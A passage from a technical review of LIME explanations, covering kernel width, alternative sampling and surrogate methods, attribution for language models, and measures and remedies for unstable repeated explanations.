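| Kernel width | Average share of features in the query's range | Equivalent samples |
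|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 27% | 4,920 |
| 1 | 35% | 2,830 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 750 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3 |

At a width of 0.5, three samples cannot determine ten coefficients and an intercept. LIME always includes the query as its first sample, with a weight of 1, which here would be almost 90% of the total. The ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients to a small fraction of their proper size. Getting the equivalent of 750 samples at this width would take about 1.5 million model runs.

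Barrera-Vicent and colleagues show that LIME's explanations can become unstable when the kernel is far too narrow. They explained a random forest trained on breast-cancer data with 30 features, and replaced LIME's straight-line distance with a count of the features that differ. This raised a typical sample's distance from 4.7 to 22.5. Because the kernel width was unchanged, the sample's weight fell from 0.51 to less than one millionth. A stability index with a maximum of 100 dropped from 99 to 9, and features moved by an average of 8.7 places in the order of importance, close to the difference of about 10 places expected between two random orders. When the researchers widened the kernel to suit the new distance, the index returned to 99 and the average shift fell to 0.2 places.

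A moderately narrower kernel can help, but the gain is often small. Laugel and colleagues compared default LIME with LIME at the best-performing reduced width for each of their five datasets. With the narrower kernel, fidelity near the query rose from 0.89 to 0.96 on the two-crescents dataset, but changed by between −0.02 and +0.03 on the four real datasets.

### Drawing samples near the query or from real records

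A program can draw samples near the query from the start, rather than drawing them across the whole dataset and giving most of them low weights. LEMON, a 2023 variant of LIME described in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, picks a random direction from the query and then a random distance, with probabilities that match the kernel. All samples then count equally, so a narrower neighbourhood does not waste any. GLIME also builds the weights into the sampling. The user still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the samples still ignore correlations between columns.

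Real records keep those correlations, and in Burger's census experiment they gave a closer match on similar people than LIME's samples did. Laugel and colleagues give two reasons for generating samples anyway. The person explaining a model may not have its training data, and earlier research found that surrogates are more accurate when artificial samples fill in the area around the query.

Correlations in real records can also be a disadvantage, because they hide which of the correlated features the model uses. In the earlier example, only artificial houses that break the pattern between rooms and floor area can reveal this. Real records still suit someone who wants accurate predictions of the model's output for similar cases.

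### Sampling at the decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues argue that, for a classifier, the samples should be drawn around the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, rather than around the query. They distinguish features that influence predictions everywhere from those that matter only in a small region. In a decision tree, for example, a split near the root affects most inputs, while a split near a leaf affects few. They claim that LIME's wide sampling hides locally important features behind globally important ones.

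Their method generates points in a growing sphere around the query until the model assigns one of them to another class. It then draws samples evenly from a small sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to the classes the model assigns them. The table gives average fidelity close to each query, measured by AUC. This is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so guessing would give 0.5.

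| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The results support the claim that default LIME misses local structure, and the calculation above explains why. However, the researchers did not compare LIME's surrogates with a global surrogate. They inferred the resemblance between them from the boundaries and fidelity scores described earlier. All the models were random forests, whose boundaries are often jagged, so the gap might be smaller for smoother models.

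Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, place the samples even closer to the boundary. Their method, published in November 2025, has four steps.

1. Draw 150 points within a small radius of the query.
2. From each point, search for a small change that makes the model predict another class.
3. From the changed point, search for a small change that restores the original class.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 150 resulting pairs, whose members lie just on either side of the boundary.

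ABLE was tested with four ways of searching on six datasets, which covered credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, cars and forest cover. Each dataset had three neural networks, making 18 models to explain. The best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME, 0.502 for GLIME, 0.516 for USLIME, which favours samples where the model is uncertain, and 0.612 for CALIME, which is designed to preserve causal relations between features. At least one version of ABLE beat all four baselines on 16 of the 18 models. The largest gap was on a forest-cover network, where the best version scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026. On one of the income networks, LIME scored higher, with 0.946 to ABLE's 0.874.

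Three of the four versions need the network's gradients, which are unavailable to a user who can only run the model. The fourth uses only the model's outputs. It averaged 0.831 and beat LIME on 16 of the 18 models, but took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME. The researchers report 300 queries for their fastest version and 5,000 for LIME, but the 300 includes only the points used to fit the surrogate. The searches that find those points also run the model.

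The comparison is not entirely fair because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to match the model within a radius of 0.2 standard deviations, while LIME had to match it across a much wider area. In a preliminary test, widening ABLE's radius to 1 lowered its R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, but that radius is still much smaller than LIME's neighbourhood. All the baselines were local methods, so the study does not show whether ABLE describes the model near a query better than one global logistic regression would.

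Both boundary methods are narrower than LIME, since they describe only what separates the query from the nearest case that the model would classify differently. A refused borrower may want exactly that, but for an applicant far from the boundary, the weights may give little information about how the model responds to small changes in the application. The methods also need classes, so they cannot explain a predicted house price unless someone first chooses a threshold.

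### Surrogates that can bend

Better samples do not help if the model curves within the neighbourhood. HF-LIME, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduced in December 2025, combines LEMON's sampling with a surrogate built from hinge functions. A hinge function is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Consider the earlier model that adds 4,000 dollars per square metre up to 100 square metres and 1,000 beyond that. Two hinges describe it exactly:

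price = price at 100 m² + 1,000 × max(0, area − 100) − 4,000 × max(0, 100 − area)

The fitting procedure, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), chooses the thresholds automatically and can multiply hinges to represent interactions between features.

The researchers explained three kinds of model on five datasets with 9 to 32 features, using six kernel widths. On average, HF-LIME's root mean squared error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON, which keeps a linear surrogate, reduced LIME's error by 47%, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement. The table shows the errors for two of the models at LIME's default kernel width.

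| Dataset | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: LEMON | Network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

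Adding hinges to LEMON's sampling lowered the error by 27% to 48% for the random forests. For the neural networks, it lowered the error by less than 10% on three datasets and by 26% on wine, and raised it by 26% on breast cancer. A forest's output changes in steps, which hinges can probably follow better than a straight line can.

LIME's errors look suspiciously large. The models return probabilities, so a surrogate that always returned 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5, yet LIME's error reached 0.985. This is probably because the test samples came from the kind of neighbourhood that LEMON and HF-LIME used for fitting, while LIME fitted its surrogate to samples from elsewhere. The comparison with LEMON is therefore more informative than the comparison with LIME. The study does not include a global surrogate.

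In March 2026, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos proposed a surrogate based on a decision tree. Their method first fits an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples, then rewrites it as a small neural network, with one layer for the tree's splits and another for its leaves. It replaces each sharp split with a smooth transition and adjusts the whole network to match the model being explained more closely.

Across the eight datasets Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used, the average R² was 0.75 for the neural tree, 0.60 for an ordinary tree and 0.51 for LIME's linear surrogate. The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of them. On California house prices, the linear surrogate scored 0.297, the ordinary tree 0.890 and the neural tree 0.960, so most of the gain came from using a tree at all. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and the neural tree 0.713, so a more flexible surrogate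 does not always fit better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compared their method with other LIME variants, but not with a global surrogate. Their definition of R² does not require fresh samples, and scoring a surrogate on the samples used to fit it would favour the more flexible one.

### What flexibility costs in readability

A linear surrogate with ten features gives the reader ten numbers. A hinge surrogate can have several thresholds per feature, and products of hinges are even harder to follow. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* describes MARS as about as easy to interpret as a linear model, and combines the coefficients of all hinges that involve a feature into one number. This combined number can mislead. In the house example, adding the two coefficients gives 1,000 − 4,000 = −3,000, although a larger area always raises the price.

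Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that a reader can still follow a path through their neural tree from the root to a leaf. In an ordinary tree that path determines the output, but with smooth splits every leaf contributes, so no single path explains the output. At the smoothness they used, an input 0.3 above a split's threshold activates that split at 0.29, where a sharp split would give 1.

They also define an explanation as the surrogate's slopes at the query, so the reader again gets one number per feature. But the reported R² is for the whole neural tree, and the slopes alone could match the model much less closely. The same problem arises when HF-LIME condenses its hinges into one number per feature. A fair comparison with LIME would measure the fidelity of the explanation the user sees. If the user needs the whole curve or tree to understand the prediction, the comparison should also count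 the extra effort of reading it.

### Linear surrogates for language models

Researchers also fit linear surrogates to language models to find which parts of a prompt led to a particular response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes an earlier method, ContextCite, which removes random parts of the context and records the probability that the language model assigns to its original response. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which suit a linear formula better because they have no upper or lower limit. The Lasso then fits one weight per part. Because a response often depends on only a few parts, the procedure can need fewer runs than there are parts.

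Users of a closed model often cannot obtain these probabilities. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) instead uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely the closed model's response is under each altered prompt. The resulting weights describe the smaller model, so they explain the closed model only if both react to the prompt in the same way.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because it found that two language models can give similar answers but respond differently to a change in the prompt. The study replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model, in a test of whether one statement follows from another. More structured prompts made different models' predictions agree more, but the changes in log-odds that the new prompts caused were almost unrelated between models. The average r² was 0.092 for the candidate prompts and 0.044 for the best ones shared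 across models. The test replaced whole system prompts instead of deleting words, so it does not directly measure how well RoPE-LIME works.

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a language model to produce the samples instead. To explain a BERT text classifier, their method masks some words and asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps, sometimes to keep the predicted class and sometimes to change it. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate to only 20 samples. They tested it on 150 texts by checking whether it gave higher weights to the words people had marked as important. On film reviews, its AUC was 0.681, about a third higher than LIME's. On ungrammatical sentences, its AUC was 0.598, compared with about 0.25 for LIME.

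The paper calls this score fidelity, but it measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier. Claude's own idea of which words matter may also have influenced the samples, since the method prefers to mask words that already seem important. LIME scored 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing its order would have scored about 0.75, which suggests a problem with the signs of the weights or with the set-up. The paper lists LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If the researchers used 0.75 with the public text code, a 20-word sentence with one word removed would have received a weight of about 0.003, leaving LIME with almost nothing to fit.

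## Measuring and reducing changes between repeated explanations

A user who explains the same prediction twice can get two different LIME explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* points out that the user cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model caused the difference. Finding out requires separate tests that each change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

### A test for each kind of change

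- To measure the change between random seeds, explain one query 20 times with the same settings and compare all 190 pairs of explanations. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines which perturbed samples LIME draws.
- To measure the change between nearly identical queries, explain the query and a few real inputs close to it. Use the same seed for all of them, or the seeds will add differences of their own.
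- To measure the change between settings, vary one setting, such as the kernel width, over a plausible range. Draw enough samples that the seed hardly matters.

Only the differences caused by changing the random seed are always errors. Explanations of two similar houses should differ if the model treats the houses differently, although LIME's default grouping of feature values into ranges also causes jumps unrelated to the model. Changing the settings can change what a coefficient measures, as turning off the ranges does, so the resulting difference isn't necessarily an error.

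To measure how much explanations change with kernel width, *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) draws 5,000 pairs of widths from a plausible range. For each pair, it divides the distance between the two resulting explanations by the difference between the widths. It then takes the median of these ratios to limit the influence of extreme values. But a user may need to know the widths at which a coefficient changes sign, so a plot of the coefficients against width is a useful addition.

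### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the overlap of the top features, also called the Jaccard index. It divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either, as in the earlier comparison of superpixels. Two top-five lists that share four features have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Two top-five lists drawn at random from a table with ten columns overlap by 0.35 on average, so a moderate score may reflect only chance. If LIME keeps all ten features, the overlap is always 1, even when the coefficients change.

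Overlap ignores the order within each list. Spearman's rank correlation measures it:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. With five features, swapping two adjacent features gives a coefficient of 0.9, while swapping the first and last gives −0.6. Kendall's W measures agreement across many runs at once, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order every time.

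Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two complementary measures. The variables stability index (VSI) is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If two runs each select five features and have four in common, that pair scores 80%. The coefficients stability index (CSI) compares the features' coefficients. For each feature, it takes the coefficient's 95% confidence interval from every run in which LIME selected the feature, and calculates the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

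The CSI can be high even when the coefficients change substantially between runs. Suppose a coefficient is 0.3 in one run and −0.3 in another, with a standard error of 0.2 in both. The intervals run from −0.09 to 0.69 and from −0.69 to 0.09. Because they overlap, the index counts the pair as stable even though the sign has reversed. If the intervals are correct, sampling noise alone keeps a pair from overlapping only about 0.6% of the time, however large the noise is. Anyone who reports the CSI should therefore include the width of the intervals.

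A measure of signs would detect the reversal. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) take, for each feature, the absolute difference between the numbers of positive and negative coefficients and divide it by the number of explanations. A feature that is positive in four explanations and negative in one scores 0.6. They then average the scores over all features. They intend the measure for similar queries as well as repeated runs, because it makes little sense to tell one loan applicant to earn more and a nearly identical applicant to earn less.

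### Where seed noise comes from

Each run draws different samples, and the surrogate misses the model's output by different amounts on each sample. These misses do not cancel exactly, so they shift the coefficients. For a yes/no feature, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

standard error ≈ s / √(n_eff × p × (1 − p))

where s is the surrogate's typical error on the samples, p is the weighted share of samples with the feature on, and n_eff is the effective sample size:

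n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 100 samples have a proximity weight of 1 and 900 have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is 109² / 100.09, or about 119. LIME runs the model 1,000 times, but its estimates are only about as precise as they would be with 119 equally weighted samples.

The formula also links stability to fidelity, since a surrogate that fits badly has a large s. With ten columns, default weights, 1,000 samples and a typical error of 0.2 in a predicted probability, the standard error is about 0.014.

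Noise of that size can easily change the order of two features. Suppose their coefficients differ by 0.02 and each has a standard error of 0.015. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.021, and noise reverses the order in about 17% of runs. Two runs then disagree on the order about 29% of the time. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors and cut the reversals to about 3%. Near ties are common in models with many features. When Visani and colleagues explained a credit model with 100 variables, LIME gave almost all of them small and similar coefficients, so the researchers reduced the data to 20 variables.

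Uneven weights also affect the CSI, because its standard error formula in effect uses the full number of samples instead of the effective number. In the example where 1,000 samples have an effective number of 119, the intervals would be about a third of their proper width, and roughly a third of the pairs would not overlap. The index is therefore better at detecting uneven weights than at detecting noise in general.

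The ridge penalty adds to the problem. When the proximity weights are tiny, it dominates the fit and shrinks the coefficients toward zero, and what remains of them depends on the few samples that happened to land near the query. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, consider this the main cause of LIME's instability on images. They calculate that, with 20 superpixels and the default kernel width of 0.25, an image with one superpixel masked gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half of them masked gets about 10⁻⁷⁰.

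That calculation uses straight-line distance, as in the 2016 paper. With the cosine distance in LIME's public code, the image with half its superpixels masked gets a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues' weights for other widths also follow the straight-line formula, so their experiments probably tested a far narrower kernel than the public code's default. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues' experiment had a similar mismatch between distance and width, and LIME also became unstable there. The mechanism explains instability in LIME with a very narrow kernel, but not in LIME as most people run it.

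For images, as for tables, the proven bound on the number of samples is too loose to help in choosing how many to use. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, the bound rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies the bound by at least 128. The bound also contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, this factor is about 6 × 10²⁷.

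### Drawing samples until the order settles

More samples always reduce seed noise, but a user does not know in advance how many are enough. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) chooses the number while LIME is running. It is unrelated to the similarly named *s-LIME* of Gaudel and colleagues.

1. Draw an initial set of samples, such as 1,000, and start selecting features with the Lasso.
2. At each step, find the two remaining features that correlate most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained.
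3. Estimate the probability that a rerun would put these two in the opposite order.
4. If the probability is too high, calculate how many samples would make it acceptable, draw them and start again.
5. Stop when the method has selected the required number of features, or when the number of samples reaches a limit.

The method compares correlations, but the arithmetic is the same for coefficients. A user might observe a difference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.021. The true difference is unknown and a rerun adds its own error, so Zhou and colleagues double the variance, which raises the estimated chance of a reversal from 17% to 25%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about six times as many samples.

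One test of S-LIME used a random forest for breast cancer and explained one patient's prediction 20 times. With ordinary LIME and 1,000 samples, the overlap between runs was 0.61 for the top feature and 1 for the top two. These figures imply that one feature came first in 15 runs and another in 5. S-LIME raised the overlap for the top feature to 1, and for the top five from 0.59 to 0.85. The top-five gains were larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, with overlap rising from 0.26 to 1 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another.

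S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 samples for the breast-cancer model and 100,000 for the sepsis model, while LIME had 1,000 for each. The experiments therefore show that more samples help, but not that S-LIME's test works better than giving LIME the larger number from the start. The test's advantage is that it can stop sampling early when the order of the features is clear. When two features matter equally, no number of samples will settle their order, and the explanation should report them as tied.

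### Replacing random samples with real records

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the randomness altogether, so every run gives the same explanation. It groups the training records into clusters, finds the training record closest to the query, and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on all the records in that record's cluster.

In tests on breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis data, with ten runs for one patient in each setting, DLIME's lists of features never changed. The average difference between LIME's lists, measured as one minus their overlap, was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks.

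The size of LIME's problem is uncertain because only one patient was tested per setting. DLIME's zero follows from its design and needed no experiment. The more serious difficulty is that each dataset had only two clusters, so the neighbourhood used to explain a patient is more like a broad class of patients than that patient's surroundings. The hepatitis data contained 80 patients, with 64 available for training, so an average cluster had 32 patients for estimating the weights of nearly 20 features. Another sample of patients might have produced quite different weights. Repeating DLIME does not reveal that uncertainty because it uses the same patients every time.

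### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME combines a new LIME fit with a prior, an estimate of each weight that the user already has. Each counts in proportion to the number of samples it is worth. Suppose the prior for a weight is 0.30 and counts as 50 samples, and a new run gives 0.10 and counts as 150. The combined weight is

(50 × 0.30 + 150 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.15

The prior is the same in every run, so seed noise falls by a quarter. Ordinary LIME already has such a prior, because its ridge penalty acts like a prior belief that every weight is zero.

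Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME, which can add prior information to LIME, by explaining predictions of Boston house prices 200 times. They took the priors from LIME explanations of similar houses. With fewer than about 200 samples, repeated runs of ordinary LIME agreed poorly, as measured by Kendall's W. An informative prior improved the agreement, and a stronger prior improved it more. Without prior information, BayLIME was no steadier than LIME.

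A prior can also make an explanation more accurate. In another test, the researchers used two image networks with a hidden trigger, a small pattern in a known location that makes the network give a wrong answer. A separate detection program supplied the prior. The overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger rose from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one network, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. The gains are small, but the detection program alone scored only 0 and 0.150. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

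They also mention global explanations as a possible source of priors. Using global weights in this way would make the choice between global and local weights a matter of degree. If the true local weights vary around the global weight with variance V, and seed noise has variance s², the most accurate mixture gives the local estimate a share of

V / (V + s²)

provided that the local estimate has no bias. With a standard deviation of 0.02 for the true weights and 0.015 for the noise, the local estimate gets 64%. In a linear model V is zero, and the mixture consists entirely of the global weight.

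### Building closeness into the sampling

Tan and colleagues' GLIME leaves out the proximity weights and draws nearby samples more often instead. With straight-line distance, each masked superpixel multiplies a sample's weight by e^(−1/σ²). Drawing images in proportion to their weights is therefore the same as keeping each superpixel with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

LIME keeps each superpixel with a probability of 50%. At a kernel width of 1, this version of GLIME keeps each one with a probability of 73% and weights all samples equally. With 20 superpixels at that width, 2,000 of LIME's unequally weighted samples would be equivalent to only about 40 equally weighted ones. Both methods approach the same coefficients as the number of samples grows.

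One study compared the top 20 superpixels across ten random seeds for 100 photographs. At a kernel width of 0.25, the overlap between LIME's sets was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

The result at that width may be less meaningful than it seems. If the experiment followed the formula as printed, GLIME kept each superpixel with a probability of 0.9999999. With 40 superpixels, all 400 samples would almost always be identical to the original photograph. The regression would then give every superpixel the same coefficient, so the explanation would be the same on every run but contain no information. At wider kernels, where this problem disappears, GLIME still needed fewer samples than LIME.

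Tan and colleagues also prove upper limits on how many samples each method needs. LIME's limit is exponentially larger, but this does not prove that LIME needs that many more samples. Another version of GLIME adds random noise to the image instead of masking parts of it. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples, but its coefficients describe the effects of small changes to the image rather than the effect of removing a region.

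### The remedies compared

In March 2026, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested several of these methods on the eight datasets they had used for their neural trees. They measured fidelity and two kinds of stability. Both kinds of stability use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. The first compares explanations from repeated runs on the same query, and the second compares a query's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. The table shows averages of their published scores.

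| Method | Repeated runs | Neighbouring queries | Fidelity (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.994 | 0.837 | 0.51 |
| GLIME | 0.994 | 0.854 | 0.66 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.48 |
| BayLIME | 0.937 | 0.784 | 0.60 |

Ordinary LIME was already so stable between runs that the remedies had almost nothing to improve. This is partly because cosine similarity can stay high even when the ranking of features changes. If two coefficients are 0.50 and 0.48 in one run and 0.48 and 0.50 in the next, the top feature has changed, but the similarity is 0.999.

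DLIME gave identical explanations when repeated on the same query, but its explanations varied more between neighbouring queries than LIME's in all eight datasets. This is probably because two neighbours can belong to different clusters and so get explanations from different regressions. GLIME had higher fidelity than LIME on every dataset, though sampling closer to the query may also make the task easier.

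The evaluation is not a fair test of BayLIME, which is designed to use real prior knowledge, because Bouyahia and Kalogeratos gave it a prior of zero for every weight. They also tested a method called sLIME, which they describe as adjusting the kernel width, but Zhou and colleagues' method adjusts the number of samples.

### Stable explanations that mislead

Fixing the seed makes LIME perfectly repeatable, but it hides the noise in the explanation without removing it. In the breast-cancer example, a fixed seed would show the same feature in first place every time, and users would not learn that another feature came first in a quarter of the runs.

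An explanation can still be wrong after all the noise is removed. LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses when the averages inside and outside the query's range cancel, and more samples only make the zero more precise. Two samplers can also each give stable explanations that contradict each other, as LIME's sampler and the resampled real records did on the top feature for 90% of the people in Burger's census experiment.

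Some methods become stable by responding less to the model. A huge ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient to nearly zero in every run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that LIME's linear surrogates stayed similar even between distant queries, and attribute this to the surrogates' rigidity rather than a good local match. Dhurandhar and colleagues' method tends to drop features whose effect changes sign near the query. This suits someone who wants safe advice on how to get a loan, but it hides the sign change from an auditor looking for erratic behaviour.

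Visani and colleagues acknowledge that a stable explanation may still represent the model poorly. In the later *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) look for the most stable explanation that still fits the model acceptably, measuring stability with the VSI and CSI and fit with R². This excludes stable explanations that fit very poorly, but a surrogate that fits distant samples well and the query badly can still pass, because its R² can be high.

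### Whether global weights are steadier

Global weights are the same for every query because there is only one set of them. Once the model and data are fixed, sensitivity and connection weights do not depend on a random seed. Permutation importance does depend on the seed because it shuffles the data at random, but averaging over several shuffles reduces this variation.

The choice of data still matters. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, the sensitivity of x₁ is 15. An estimate from 200 random rows would have a standard error of about 0.6, and one from 10,000 rows about 0.09. The sensitivity of x₂ is 5, so even an estimate from 200 rows would almost never rank x₂ above x₁.

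Global weights are much less steady for features that rarely matter. The earlier feature, which contributes 10 to one prediction in a hundred and nothing to the rest, has an average contribution of 0.1. But a sample of 200 rows has a 13% chance of containing none of the affected predictions, in which case the feature's global weight would be zero. LIME could still detect the effect when explaining an affected prediction.

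Retraining the model can change global weights far more than resampling the data does. In a model of house prices, for example, if the number of rooms and the floor area are almost interchangeable, one trained model may rely on area and the next on rooms. The global weights then change completely, and so should the local ones. This is not an error for a bank that has to explain the model it uses, but it is a serious uncertainty for a researcher who wants to know what drives house prices, and neither kind of weight removes it.

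A global surrogate adds instability if its form is sensitive to small changes in the data. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found decision trees that imitate a whole model are also unstable. When two features are almost equally good for the first split, a small change in the data can alter every split below it.

None of these studies of repeated explanations retrained the model to compare LIME's weights with global ones. A researcher could train 20 models on resampled data, then compute each model's global weights and its LIME explanations of the same queries. Repeating LIME with new seeds on one of the models would separate seed noise from the effect of retraining.

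The same repeated runs can show whether the differences between queries are real. The variance of a LIME coefficient across queries is approximately V + s², where V is the real variance between queries and s² is the variance between repeated runs on a single query. If the variance is 0.0010 across queries and 0.0009 across seeds, V is about 0.0001, and nearly all the apparent local variation is noise. The ranges should be off for this test, because they make LIME's coefficients differ between queries even when the model is linear.
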